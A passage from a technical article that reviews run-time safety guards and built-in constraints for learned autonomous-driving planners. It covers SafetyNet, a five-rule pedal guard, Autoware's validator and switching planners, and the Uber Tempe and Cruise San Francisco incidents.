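For the car behind the van, two levels would be enough. The planner first finds the smallest clearance shortfall any plan can achieve. It then treats that value as a hard limit and minimises the weighted cost of the line and the delay. In the blocked lane the smallest shortfall is zero, and the car drives Plan C. When a child runs out and every plan falls short, the planner still returns a plan, and the weights on the line and the delay cannot enlarge the shortfall. This method takes two solves instead of one. Two solves at W-SQP's median of 28 milliseconds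 would fit into a tenth of a second, but each of its slowest solves took longer than that on its own.

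## Checking a learned planner's output before the vehicle moves

A hard limit inside an optimiser constrains only the plans that the optimiser produces. When a neural network outputs the trajectory directly, no such limit prevents it from producing Plan B, which passes the oncoming car too closely. Engineers therefore place a run-time guard between the network and the vehicle's controls.

A guard can *project* the command, replacing it with the nearest one that meets the conditions. If the planner offers several trajectories, the guard can *select*, discarding those that fail and taking the best of the rest. It can also *switch* to a fallback planner, which is a different program. Given Plan B, a projecting guard turns acceleration into braking, and the car stays behind the van. A selecting guard can pick Plan C if the planner listed it. A switching guard is limited to what the fallback planner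 can do, which in many designs is only to stop.

Some components between the planner and the vehicle repair a plan without checking that it is safe. The method in *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) smooths the middle of a trajectory and leaves its endpoint unchanged. In one set of simulated scenes, 44% of the positions planned by a network called VaVAM broke a limit on acceleration, jerk or turning. After smoothing, none did, and the driving score rose from 23.1 to 39.6 out of 100. But in a wider test of five networks, three scored slightly worse at avoiding collisions after smoothing. The smoother has no information about other road users, and Zhang and colleagues write that a separate safety layer may still be necessary.

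### From Simplex to SafetyNet

Control engineers paired complex software with a simple backup long before neural networks drove cars. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), a complex controller normally runs the machine, with a simple, well-tested controller as backup. A decision module switches to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state from which that controller can't recover.

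The decision module has to hand over control while the simple controller still has room to stop the car. If the simple controller brakes at 4 m/s², a car travelling at 15 m/s needs 28 m to stop. If the handover happens when a stationary obstacle is 1.5 seconds away, or 22.5 m, the simple controller cannot prevent a crash.

Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *SafetyNet*, applied the idea to a learned planner at Woven Planet, a Toyota company. Their network learned from 300 hours of human driving in San Francisco and Palo Alto. A rule-based layer then tested each trajectory in three ways:

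- whether its acceleration, jerk and curvature stayed within the vehicle's limits, which the team often tightened for comfort;
- whether it ran a red light or stop sign, violated another driver's right of way, or left the drivable surface;
- whether it overlapped the predicted position of another road user, or came too close in distance or time.

If a trajectory failed any test, the layer generated alternatives that followed the lane and either kept a steady speed, kept a distance or made an emergency stop. It ran the same tests on these and chose the one closest to the network's original plan.

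| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Network alone | With the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Falling well behind the human driver | 213.9 | 277.0 |

Adding the layer reduced collisions by 95%. That figure counts any approach within 5 cm of a road boundary, obstacle or road user as a collision, even without contact. Networks trained on less than 50 hours of driving also had few collisions with the layer, which suggests that most of the safety came from the layer and that extra training mainly improved the driving.

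The team then drove more than 150 miles in San Francisco with safety drivers on board, and the layer was in control about 7.9% of the time. At the simulated rate of 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles, a car would average fewer than one collision over that distance, so the road test cannot confirm the rate. Niendorf and Agon announced in *Deploying a Machine-Learned Planner for Autonomous Vehicles in San Francisco* that the learned planner had become the default on the company's vehicles in San Francisco and Palo Alto.

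Vitelli and colleagues also describe a failure in simulation. The network had driven the car close to the dividing line, which the tests allowed, when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed. The layer switched to a fallback, but the fallback could no longer keep a comfortable distance. This is the Simplex problem of handing over too late. Each earlier trajectory had passed the tests, but together they had left the fallback too little room.

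### Five rules between a network and the pedals

The guard that Patiño Idarraga and colleagues published in August 2026 acts later than SafetyNet. It corrects the final command instead of the trajectory. The command consists of a steering value $s$ and a single pedal value $u$, which ranges from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full throttle). Each of the guard's five rules produces one bound.

| Rule | What the bound depends on | What it limits |
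|---|---|---|
| Collision on the planned path | distance and speed of objects near the path | throttle and brake |
| Speed limit | the car's speed and an urban ceiling | throttle and brake |
| Red light | distance to the stop line | throttle and brake |
| Pedestrian | distance to a person in or about to enter the area ahead | throttle and brake |
| Steering stability | the car's speed | steering |

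The red-light rule shows how a distance becomes a bound. From the distance $d$ to the stop line and a preset braking rate $a$, the guard computes the highest speed from which the car can still stop, and compares it with the present speed $v$:

$$v_{\text{stop}}=\sqrt{2ad},\qquad g=\frac{v_{\text{stop}}-v}{v_c},$$

where $v_c$ scales the difference to the range of the pedals and the guard cuts off $g$ at −1 and 1. Suppose $a$ is 4 m/s², $v_c$ is 5 m/s and the stop line is 12.5 m away, so that $v_{\text{stop}}$ is 10 m/s. These values are illustrative. At 8 m/s the bound is 0.4, and a throttle command of 0.3 passes unchanged. At 13 m/s the bound is −0.6, and the guard replaces any throttle with fairly hard braking.

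The collision rule uses a stopping distance in the style of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. It detects objects through two channels. One combines camera detections with radar speeds, and the other uses radar alone and reacts to anything solid. In one test the network accelerated towards a wall painted to look like open road, and the guard stopped the car because the radar still detected a surface.

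Because each rule limits only one of the two controls, the allowed command nearest to the network's is simple to compute:

$$u^*=\min(u_0,\;g_{\text{collision}},\;g_{\text{speed}},\;g_{\text{red}},\;g_{\text{pedestrian}}),$$

where $u_0$ is the network's pedal command, and the guard trims the steering to its own bound. Full braking is always available, so at least one pedal command is always allowed.

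The guard uses preset braking rates and does not measure grip. Its steering bound varies inversely with the square of the speed, as a limit on sideways acceleration requires, but never falls below a fixed floor. If that floor were 0.05 radians at the front wheels of a car 2.9 m between axles, the guard would permit almost 11 m/s² of sideways acceleration at 25 m/s, more than dry asphalt can supply. In town, the speed rule should prevent this by keeping the car well below 25 m/s.

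### Fewer collisions, more waiting

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues tested the guard on Fail2Drive's 100 pairs of routes with three random seeds, giving 300 drives on familiar routes and 300 on unfamiliar ones.

| | TFv6 alone | TFv6 with the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar routes completed cleanly | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Driving score, unfamiliar routes | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Familiar routes completed cleanly | 93.3% | 92.3% |
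| Driving score, familiar routes | 90.2 | 86.7 |

On the unfamiliar routes, pedestrian collisions fell from 6.3% of drives to 3.0%, collisions with fixed scenery from 15.0% to 7.7%, and collisions with vehicles from 4.7% to 3.3%. The reported reduction of "up to 53%" refers to pedestrian collisions, which fell from about 19 drives to about 9. Vehicle collisions fell from about 14 drives to about 10, too few to support a firm conclusion.

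However, the share of drives with an infraction for driving too slowly rose from 72.3% to 92.0%, and timeouts rose by 5 to 8 percentage points. The collision rule blocks all throttle while an object is on the planned path and not clearly pulling away, so a car whose network never plans a way around the van stays stopped until time runs out. The driving score hardly changed because it deducts points for stalling as well as for collisions. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues reasonably object that a benchmark should not let the penalty for a cautious stop cancel the gain from avoiding a crash.

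The claim that the guard preserves ordinary driving is weaker. On Bench2Drive, a second benchmark whose scenarios the network already handles well, the share of routes completed cleanly fell from 99.0% to 94.8%, so failures rose from 1.0% to 5.2%. Ordinary driving resembles these familiar routes far more than the staged hazards, so a fleet would encounter these added failures more often than the guard's benefit.

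The figures for TFv6 alone come from the benchmark's public leaderboard, while the team ran the guarded version itself with the same network weights. Any difference between the two set-ups would therefore look like an effect of the guard. The gain of 10.6 points is about three standard errors if all 300 drives are independent. If the three seeds on a route tend to end the same way, the sample is closer to 100 routes and the gain is under two standard errors. An improvement is plausible, since a component that brakes for objects should reduce collisions, but rerunning both versions on one machine would settle its size.

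The guard enforces a red light as strictly as a collision limit. For a car standing at the stop line, $d$ and $v$ are both zero, so the red-light bound is zero and the guard removes any throttle. The car can't creep forward to let an ambulance through or move away from a lorry that is about to hit it from behind. None of the five rules mentions solid lines, so the guard would allow Plan C without anyone having decided that the blocked lane justifies crossing one.

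Braking can also be unsafe. If another oncoming car appears while the vehicle is beside the van, the guard can stop the vehicle in the wrong lane when finishing the pass might have been better. Fail-safe planning avoids this by checking, before the vehicle pulls out, that a safe stop will be available, but this guard checks only the current command.

### What the guard takes from the network

A guard helps most when it fails in different situations from the planner. Suppose the planner and a guard with its own detector each miss one pedestrian in a thousand. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same pedestrian once in a million. If a tenth of the planner's misses happen in scenes where the guard's detector also fails, such as a person in dark clothes at night, both miss at least one pedestrian in ten thousand, which is a hundred times worse. If the guard uses the planner's own detections,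 it misses every pedestrian the planner misses.

The guard on TFv6 is close to this last case. It takes its camera detections and overhead map from the same network pass that produced the command. For a red light, it weights the bound by the network's confidence, so a less certain detection restricts the car less. Only the radar input is partly independent of the network, and the guard counts a radar return only if it lies near the network's planned path.

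Narrowing the corridor that the guard watches during a planned swing to one side can also make the guard miss an obstacle. In another illustrative example, the corridor reaches 1.5 m to either side of the path and the car is 1.8 m wide. If the path passes 1.2 m from the corner of the van, the car clears the van by 30 cm. But the van is inside the corridor, so the guard would block the manoeuvre for as long as the van stood there. Narrowing the corridor to 1 m on either side lets the car pass. However, if the network swings sideways by mistake and passes a parked motorcycle at the same distance, the same narrowing leaves the motorcycle outside the corridor, and the guard no longer responds to it.

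Every command passes through the guard, and the network can't skip it. But the guard's fixed formulas take several of their inputs from a learned component, so the network can change what the guard enforces by failing to detect an object, reporting low confidence in a red light, or planning a swerve. The term "non-overridable" therefore describes the program code much better than it describes the car's behaviour.

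Running the guard on a separate computer would solve only part of this. It would protect the guard from crashes and delays in the network's software, as Odinokov and Yavorskiy's isolation requirement specifies, but the guard would still miss the pedestrian if its list of objects came from the network. Separate sensors and detection software would address that failure, as would a corridor computed from the car's measured speed and steering angle, which the network could not narrow by outputting a different plan.

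A fixed area ahead of the car makes it brake for parked cars at the kerb and for oncoming traffic in bends, so Patiño Idarraga and colleagues make the checked area follow the planned path. A guard that is more independent of the planner has less information about where the car is going, so it brakes for more things that are not in the way, which gives engineers a reason to weaken it.

### Autoware's gate and its defaults

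Autoware, an open-source driving system, is building a guard that selects among candidate trajectories. *Architecture 2.0* describes a design in which any number of planners, learned or rule-based, produce the candidates. A safety gate removes those that fail its checks, and a ranking step picks one of the rest. According to *Detailed architectural interface*, the built-in checks cover the vehicle's limits, map boundaries the vehicle may not cross, traffic lights and crosswalks. The ranking depends on each candidate's safety risk and on which planner produced it.

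A gate can choose only from the plans it receives. Autoware's learned planner produces one candidate by default, and the backup planner only follows the centre of the lane. If the gate rejected the learned plan while the vehicle was behind the van, it would have no plan for getting around the van.

Version 2.0.0 does not yet start this selector. When a user chooses the learned planner, the software applies some corrections and passes the first candidate to an older component, the planning validator. Autoware's *Planning component design* explains that the validator is independent of the planning modules so that a minimum level of safety remains when users change those modules. The validator checks for problems such as collisions at intersections and with vehicles behind.

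In Autoware's *Planning Validator*, a setting determines what happens to a trajectory that fails validation. With the default value of 0, the component publishes the invalid trajectory unchanged and reports an error, so the trajectory still reaches the controls unless another part of the system reacts to the error. Other values replace it with the last valid trajectory, with or without a gentle stop.

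The default thresholds are loose too. Autoware's *Trajectory Checker* accepts sideways acceleration of up to 9.8 m/s², although a dry road supports only about 7 or 8 m/s². It accepts a curvature of 2 per metre, a turn with a radius of half a metre. The distance check allows a trajectory to lie up to 100 m to the side of the car. Thresholds this loose can catch corrupted data but will miss dangerous driving. The check for sudden sideways jumps is stricter. If the trajectory moves more than half a metre sideways from one update to the next, the validator by default returns to the last valid trajectory and stops the car gently.

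Autoware's *Trajectory safety filter* documents a related component that has no filters active by default. Its optional collision filter rejects a plan if the time to collision is less than 2 seconds. At the filter's top speed of 16.7 m/s, a stationary obstacle 2 seconds away is 33 m ahead, but stopping at 4 m/s² takes 35 m. The threshold therefore leaves enough room to stop only if the fallback brakes harder than 4 m/s².

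Autoware is presented as a platform for others to adapt, with no guarantee of complete safety, so a company that builds a vehicle on it is supposed to set its own values. Still, a validator in a system diagram means little until its settings are known. The closest thing to an independent guard in the design is the control software's emergency braking, which works from raw point clouds and has to function even when localization or object tracking has failed.

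### Switching to a second planner

*Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (Janssen, Braat and colleagues, October 2026) describes a switching guard. An older network, TransFuser++, drives in normal conditions. A supervising component predicts where the network's path will take the car and adds up the risks along it. If the highest total exceeds 0.7, an optimiser takes over and plans a low-risk path.

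The team tested the system in 160 simulated scenarios in which a car or an ambulance ran a red light at an intersection. The scenarios varied in trigger distance, speed, vehicle and intersection.

| Scenarios with | TransFuser++ alone | With the second planner | TFv6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle collision | 48 | 5 | 8 |
| Collision with trees or fences | 0 | 7 | 0 |

Vehicle collisions fell by 89%, but the system also hit roadside objects in seven scenarios, while the network alone never hit any. All seven happened at one intersection, when the optimiser steered away from the other vehicle more sharply than the car could follow. The optimiser's steering limits allowed the wheels to turn at 1.5 radians per second, three times the rate that Polack and colleagues allow, and the separate steering controller did not carry out the optimiser's plan accurately. A fallback must stay within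 feasibility limits at least as reliably as the planner it replaces, because it takes over when little room is left.

TFv6, a newer network with no guard, did better than the guarded older network when both kinds of collision were counted. In this narrow test, improving the planner helped as much as adding a guard. The two could be combined, but nobody in this study tried the second planner on TFv6.

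The test conditions favored the guard because the simulator supplied the true speeds of other vehicles, their lanes, the map and whether a vehicle was an ambulance or a car. The simulation also waited for the software, which ran slower than real time. Janssen and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.7 by experiment and list a more principled choice as future work.

The switch depends on a sum that puts physical and semantic risks on one scale. Driving in an oncoming lane adds 3 to the total, so Plan C exceeds the threshold as soon as the car crosses over, even on an empty road. Control then passes to the optimiser, which weighs the lane, the line and the van against one another in a single objective. Although the guard's trigger is fixed, the optimiser can still trade clearance against the other terms.

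### What companies say about their own guards

Waymo, NVIDIA and Mobileye describe similar arrangements. Waymo wrote in December 2025 that its driving model produces both trajectories and signals for validating them. As with the guard on TFv6, an error in a shared part of the model could affect both the trajectory and its check. NVIDIA says its DRIVE AV software runs a network that does the main driving in parallel with a conventional system that adds safety guardrails.

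Mobileye calls its scheme primary, guardian and fallback. The guardian checks whether the primary system's output is valid. If the guardian accepts the output, the car follows it. Otherwise, the car follows the fallback system. A wrong decision therefore requires at least two of the three parts to fail at once. This happens when the guardian accepts a bad primary output, when the primary and fallback outputs are both bad, or when the guardian rejects a good primary output and the fallback output is bad. The scheme gives a low failure rate only if the parts rarely fail together.

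These descriptions come from the companies that sell the systems and are not evidence that the guards work. Crash statistics cannot show this either, because they measure the whole vehicle. A fleet could have a good record because its guard intervenes well or because its planner rarely needs correcting. To distinguish these explanations, a company would have to publish how often the guard intervened and what would have happened if the vehicle had followed the planner's command.

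The research prototypes are more open. Outsiders can repeat the Fail2Drive test because the benchmark and the TFv6 weights are public, and anyone can read Autoware's code. But the reported results for SafetyNet, the guard on TFv6 and the dual-process system come from the teams that built them. Outside investigators have examined how such systems behave on the road most closely after someone was hurt.

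### Tempe, 2018

In March 2018 a test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path.

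The system recognised an emergency about 1.2 seconds before the impact, then held back its response for one second. Uber had added this delay, which it called action suppression, because false alarms could make the car brake hard. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it slowed gently and sounded an alert for the human operator, who had been looking at a phone.

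The car traveled about 18 m during the second in which braking was suppressed. Braking at 7 m/s² from the moment of recognition, with no brake delay, would have cut the impact speed from about 17 m/s to roughly 8 m/s. The car could no longer avoid the collision by then, but braking could still have removed most of the impact energy. A rule that brakes hard only when a crash is avoidable misses the chance to reduce harm in unavoidable crashes, where a ranked measure of harm, such as impact energy in a rulebook, can still rank one plan above another.

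The Volvo also had factory-fitted emergency braking that ran on separate software, but Uber had switched it off for automated driving. The brakes worked and the tyres had grip, but the system's design allowed other parts to hold back the response. The NTSB mainly blamed the operator's failure to watch the road and also cited Uber's inadequate safety procedures. Uber later removed the delay and changed the software to brake to reduce the severity of a crash it could not prevent.

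### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and began a minimal-risk manoeuvre, which meant pulling over out of traffic. The woman was under the robotaxi, which dragged her about 6 m at up to 12 km/h before it stopped again. The engineering firm Exponent reported these findings after examining the data for an inquiry that Cruise commissioned.

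Pulling over after a light side impact is sensible because a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard. But this is a semantic rule, and here it led the car to break the most basic collision limit. The software chose the manoeuvre based on how it classified the crash, and had no separate condition that kept the car still while a person might be underneath. Designers tend to assume that the fallback plan is safe, so it may be the only plan that is never checked.

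California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. In November Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles so that they would stay stopped after a collision of this kind. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues cite the case as an example of how a single mishandled event can stall a whole programme. It is not clear that their own guard would have helped, because it checks for people and objects ahead of the car and along its path.

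## Building limits and rules into the planner itself

A guard can block Plan B, which passes too close to the oncoming car, but the planner's car will then stay behind the van unless the network also proposes Plan C. Engineers therefore try to build the requirements into the network as well. They can do this in the output layer, in the training loss or reward, in the sampling steps of a generative model, or in the scoring of candidate trajectories. An output layer can guarantee a limit whatever the network has learned. A loss or reward makes the limit hold on average, in situations like those in training. Learned scores and guidance during sampling only make the planner more likely to stay within it.

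### Limits in the output layer

If a network outputs controls instead of positions, the planner can bound them directly. Suppose the network produces an unbounded number $z$ and the planner computes the acceleration as

$$a=-1+7\tanh z .$$

Since $\tanh z$ lies between −1 and 1, the acceleration lies between −8 and +6 m/s² for every input. A bicycle model then turns acceleration and steering into positions, so the path is only as realistic as that model. The acceleration bounds also don't account for snow.

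A path the car can drive may still lead into another vehicle. In *Learning Soft Driving Constraints from Vectorized Scene Embeddings while Imitating Expert Trajectories*, Saeidi Mobarakeh, Khamidehi and colleagues (2024) pass every candidate trajectory through a bicycle model to keep it drivable. Without further constraints, their planner collided in 29.6% of test scenarios from InD, a set of traffic recordings from intersections.

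To prevent collisions, an output layer has to take the obstacles into account. Wang, Fang and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Supervised Path Planning in Unstructured Environments via Global-Guided Differentiable Hard Constraint Projection*, add a layer that projects the network's path onto the set of paths that meet three limits: curvature, spacing between points, and clearance from obstacles. The layer rewrites each inequality $g(p)\le 0$ as an equation,

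$$g(p)+s^2=0 .$$

Here $s^2$ is the margin by which the constraint is satisfied, whereas the slack in a soft constraint is the amount by which it is violated. The layer then solves the equations with Newton's method. At each step, it replaces them with linear approximations and makes the smallest change to $p$ and $s$ that solves those approximations.

Suppose one point of the path is 0.6 m from the van and the limit is 1 m, so $g=1-y$, where $y$ is the distance from the van. With $s$ starting at 0.1, the first step moves the point to 0.994 m and the second to 1.0004 m, which is within the layer's tolerance. A real path has many points, and moving one to gain clearance can make a bend too sharp, so the layer may need many more steps. It stops after 50 regardless of the result.

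Wang and colleagues tested the method on 20,000 simulated scenes, each with eight random stationary obstacles. A path succeeded if it ended within a metre of the goal without a collision. In 2,000 scenes, a simulated car also drove the planned paths.

| Planner | Successful paths | Successful drives |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained with soft penalties only | 55.2% | 41.7% |
| Network with projection | 88.8% | 80.4% |
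| Hybrid A*, a conventional search method | 98.8% | 94.7% |

Hybrid A* took 12 seconds per path on a desktop processor, while the network with projection took 94 milliseconds on a small embedded computer.

The projection prevented many collisions, but it did not guarantee that paths met the limits. Allowing 100 steps instead of 50 raised the success rate to 89.8%, so some paths had failed because the layer ran out of steps. Some projected paths turned too sharply. On a measure where 1 means every point meets the curvature limit, projected paths averaged 0.989, slightly worse than the 0.998 averaged by the network without projection. The layer gives the steering limit no priority over clearance, so it may have gained clearance by bending the path more than the car can follow. A designer could make these constraints hard by rejecting any path that still breaks one after the last step, but the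 car would then need a fallback.

### Rule costs in the training loss

A diffusion planner learns by removing noise added to recorded trajectories. On the road, it starts from random noise and removes it in several steps to produce a trajectory. Different starting noise can lead to different manoeuvres, such as waiting behind the van or passing it.

In September 2026, Ye, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Explain While Planning*, fine-tuned an existing diffusion planner with six rule costs. If $z$ is the amount by which a trajectory breaks a rule at one moment and $\sigma$ is a scale for that rule, the cost at that moment is approximately

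$$\left[\max\!\left(0,\frac{z}{\sigma}\right)\right]^2 .$$

| Rule | What counts as a violation | Scale $\sigma$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | less clearance than required | 0.5 m | 2.5 |
| Lane | car body outside the route corridor | 0.5 m | 0.8 |
| Speed | driving above the legal limit | 1 m/s | 0.8 |
| Vehicle limits | acceleration above 6, braking above 8 or sideways acceleration above 4.5 m/s²; too tight a curve | 1 m/s² (0.05 per metre for curvature) | 0.5 |
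| Comfort | jerk above 8.37 m/s³ or abrupt steering | 1 m/s³ (0.1 for steering) | 0.8 |
| Progress | falling short of a target point on the route | 5 m | 1.5 |

The training loss adds these costs to the usual imitation error $L_{\text{diff}}$:

$$L=L_{\text{diff}}+0.004\sum_i w_i\,\frac{J_i}{s_i},$$

where $J_i$ is the cost of rule $i$ over the trajectory, $w_i$ is its weight and $s_i$ is a running average of $J_i$. Dividing by the average puts the rules on a common scale, which avoids the mixed units that made W-SQP's weights hard to compare.

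In training, the limits set by the vehicle itself have the lowest of the six weights, below comfort and progress. The collision rule requires a gap of half a metre plus an allowance that grows with the closing speed. For two cars closing at 30 m/s, the required gap is 137 m, but the cost excludes anything more than 20 m away.

A red light only moves the progress target to 2 m before the stop line. The progress cost applies to trajectories that fall short of the target, so a trajectory that runs the light is not penalized for it. The planner may still stop at red lights because the recorded drivers did.

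Ye and colleagues tested the planner in nuPlan, a simulator that replays recorded scenes with traffic that reacts to the car. Scores are out of 100, and each cell lists the original planner's score first and the score of the version trained with rules second.

| Test set | Overall score | Collision score | Progress score |
|---|---|---|---|
| General validation scenes | 82.7 → 81.4 | 93.0 → 94.0 | 96.6 → 94.9 |
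| Random test scenes | 82.8 → 84.5 | 94.1 → 96.4 | 97.7 → 96.9 |
| Hard test scenes | 68.9 → 70.6 | 87.0 → 92.1 | 92.7 → 90.1 |

With the rules, the planner avoided more collisions and made less progress on all three sets. Some of the collision gain came from the extra training, since fine-tuning without rules raised the collision score on the hard scenes to 88.4. Ye and colleagues report one random seed for the fine-tuning and no confidence intervals, so the overall differences of one or two points may be noise, but the collision scores improved on every set. The collision scores still fall short of 100 because the rules act only during training and nothing checks the finished trajectory.

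The planner also has an output that estimates how strongly each rule influences the current trajectory. When the estimate for the collision rule was in its top 10%, a collision in the next two seconds was about 1.6 times as common as usual. This makes the estimate a weak warning, and it doesn't affect which trajectory the car follows.

### Guidance while the planner is sampling

*Guidance* leaves the trained network unchanged. Between denoising steps, the planner computes the cost of a rule and shifts the trajectory in the direction that lowers it:

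$$x\leftarrow x-\eta\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial x},$$

where $x$ is the trajectory and $\eta$ is the step size.

Ye and colleagues' collision cost illustrates the effect of one such step. Suppose a half-finished trajectory passes the stopped van with gaps of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 m at three successive points. The rule requires a gap of 0.5 m because the car is moving past the van, not towards it.

1. The shortfalls are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 m. With a scale of 0.5 m, the costs are 0.04, 0.36 and 0.04, or 0.44 in total.
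2. For a gap $d$, the gradient is $-2(0.5-d)/0.5^2$, which gives −0.8, −2.4 and −0.8 per metre. The negative sign means that a larger gap lowers the cost.
3. With $\eta=0.05$, the points move away from the van by 4, 12 and 4 cm. The new gaps are 0.44, 0.32 and 0.44 m, and the total cost falls to 0.16.

Each guidance step removes 40% of the remaining shortfall, so the trajectory approaches the limit without reaching it, as with the quadratic penalty. The network may also move the trajectory back towards what was common in its training data. If each denoising step adds 5 cm back to the shortfall at the middle point, the shortfall there after each guidance step settles at 7.5 cm. Guidance also moves the car further over the solid line, which the collision cost does not penalize.

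In the one comparison that Ye and colleagues report, guiding the original planner with a collision cost made it collide more often on the hard scenes. Its collision score fell from 87.0 to 76.7 and its comfort score from 85.3 to 60.7. One possible reason is that the shifts produced trajectories unlike any the network had learned to denoise. Guidance also raised the average computing time from 251 to 571 milliseconds per plan. The comparison covers only one form of guidance, so a better-tuned version might do better.

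A planner can also apply limits before sampling begins. *FIRE-Drive* (Xie, Feng and colleagues, 2026) computes the area that is both drivable and within the car's reach, and moves the early points of each starting trajectory into it. The network then refines these trajectories and can move them back out of the area. The network also predicts the drivable area, so an error in that prediction would put the starting trajectories in the wrong place.

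### Scoring the candidates

When a planner produces several trajectories, it has to choose one. Saeidi Mobarakeh and colleagues give each trajectory $\tau$ a reward $r$ for resembling human driving and a constraint value $c$ between 0 and 1, where 0 stands for a violation. The probability of choosing it is

$$P(\tau)=\frac{c(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)}}{\sum_i c(\tau_i)\,e^{r(\tau_i)}} .$$

Suppose Plan B has a reward of 2 and a constraint value of 0.1, while Plan C has a reward of 1 and a constraint value of 0.9. The planner would choose B with a probability of 73% based on reward alone, but only 23% once the constraint values are included. If B's reward were 5, that second probability would rise to 86%. A constraint value of zero would rule a plan out, but the network's output function never reaches zero, so a large enough reward can always outweigh a low constraint value.

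During training, the researchers label a trajectory 0 if it leads to a collision, leaves the map or leaves the car stuck. A stationary car counts as stuck only if it has waited for a set time and could have moved safely, so Plan A is acceptable while cars keep coming the other way but becomes a violation once the road is clear. The trajectory closest to the human drive gets the label 1.

| Constraints used in training | Collisions on InD | Destination reached without a collision |
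|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 60.3% |
| Collision | 22.9% | 67.0% |
| Collision, leaving the map, stuck | 24.6% | 69.2% |

These figures are averages over five training runs. With the other two constraints added, more cars reached their destination, but there were slightly more collisions than with the collision constraint alone. On a second dataset of motorway congestion, the full set of constraints had the lowest collision rate, 27.1% compared with 36.9% without constraints. On both datasets, more than a fifth of the scenarios still ended in a collision, so a learned constraint value cannot replace a collision limit.

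### Rules learned from human driving

Nobody has written down every convention of driving, so some researchers try to infer the rules from recordings. *DRIVE* learns a function $\phi$ that should be low when a car's next movement is typical of human drivers and high when it is unusual. It models the probability of moving from state $s_t$ to state $s_{t+1}$ as

$$p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t)\propto e^{-\phi(s_t,s_{t+1})},$$

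and the planner accepts a movement if $\phi\le 0.05$. A separate optimiser enforces the hard constraints, including a 10 m gap to the car in front.

*DRIVE* reports that its planner broke the learned constraint 0.0% of the time. But *DRIVE* uses the learned function $\phi$ itself to define a violation, and all three rival planners also scored 0.0% in the main test. The scores may be this low because the training objective, as *DRIVE* states it, rewards a low $\phi$ for recorded movements but does not require a high $\phi$ for any others, so a function that accepts every movement would fit the data perfectly. *DRIVE*'s planner broke the hard collision constraint 1.2% of the time in the main test and 4.7% of the time at roundabouts.

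Even with a better objective, $\phi$ would measure how rare a behavior is, not whether it is wrong. If most drivers in the recordings exceed the limit by 5 km/h, $\phi$ is low for mild speeding. Crossing a solid line to pass a stopped van is rare, so $\phi$ is high even when the road is clear and the driver is right to cross. A planner that followed $\phi$ would therefore speed slightly and stay behind the van.

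When the exceptions do appear in the data, imitation can learn them without the reasons behind them. One driver crosses the line because a van has broken down, and another because a queue is moving slowly. If the network's inputs do not distinguish a broken-down van from one waiting in a queue, it learns to cross the line in both cases. Saeidi Mobarakeh and colleagues' labelling also ignores the reason for a manoeuvre, because the candidate nearest the human drive always counts as compliant. Ye and colleagues' planner bases its progress target on how far the human drove, when that is known, so the progress cost works against the speed rule if the human was speeding.

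Separating good reasons for breaking a traffic rule from bad ones would require labels for the reasons. The planner could take a blocked lane, an officer's signal or an approaching ambulance as inputs, and a reviewer could mark the recordings in which one of these justified the violation. Without such labels, a designer can more safely use human driving to train a planner in comfort and style than in when to break the law.

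### Training on the NAVSIM score

NAVSIM is a benchmark that scores a four-second plan on scenes from recorded drives. Other road users follow the recording whatever the car does. The first version computes

$$\text{score}=N\times D\times\frac{5T+5P+2C}{12}.$$

$N$ is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 0 if it hits another road user. $D$ is 1 if the whole car stays on the drivable surface and 0 otherwise. The fraction is a weighted average of time to collision ($T$), progress ($P$) and comfort ($C$). A collision with a pedestrian therefore reduces the scene's score to zero, while an uncomfortable ride lowers it by at most a sixth.

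In a single scene, $N$ and $D$ resemble hard constraints, because no amount of progress can raise a score of zero. But training maximises the average score over many uncertain scenes. Suppose one plan has a 2% chance of hitting another car and otherwise earns full marks, while a second has no such chance but makes 10% less progress. Their expected scores are 0.98 and 0.958, so training favours the riskier plan, and would do so for any collision risk below about 4.2%. The score also treats a slow bump and a fast crash into the same car alike, so it gives a planner no reason to brake when it can no longer avoid a collision.

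A designer can use the same terms without multiplying them. *FeasibleFlow* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner from Bosch that predicts where the car's body would fit at each future moment, with margins of 0, 0.5, 1 and 2 m. The planner generates this map of free space together with its trajectories. In the last stage of training, the reward compares each trajectory with a reference trajectory on five safety measures. Extra progress counts as an improvement only if the trajectory is at least as good as the reference on all five.

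This training raised progress from 84.0 to 85.4 and drivable-area compliance from 97.4 to 98.6, but the collision term stayed at 97.9. This may be because trajectories are judged relative to a reference, so if the reference hits something, another trajectory that is just as unsafe but makes more progress counts as better. Li and colleagues also found that giving the network the predicted map only as an input left the total at 87.8, the same as without it. The total rose to 88.4 when the network generated the map and the trajectories together, and to 90.1 with all their changes.

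*FeaXDrive2* (Leng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the corners of the car. Many planners predict the path of a single reference point, which can clear a parked van while the car's front corner hits it. This planner calculates where the corners would be along the trajectory as it is being generated, and uses camera features from beside the car's body at those positions. The researchers then trained it further on scenes in which the original version had collided or nearly collided.

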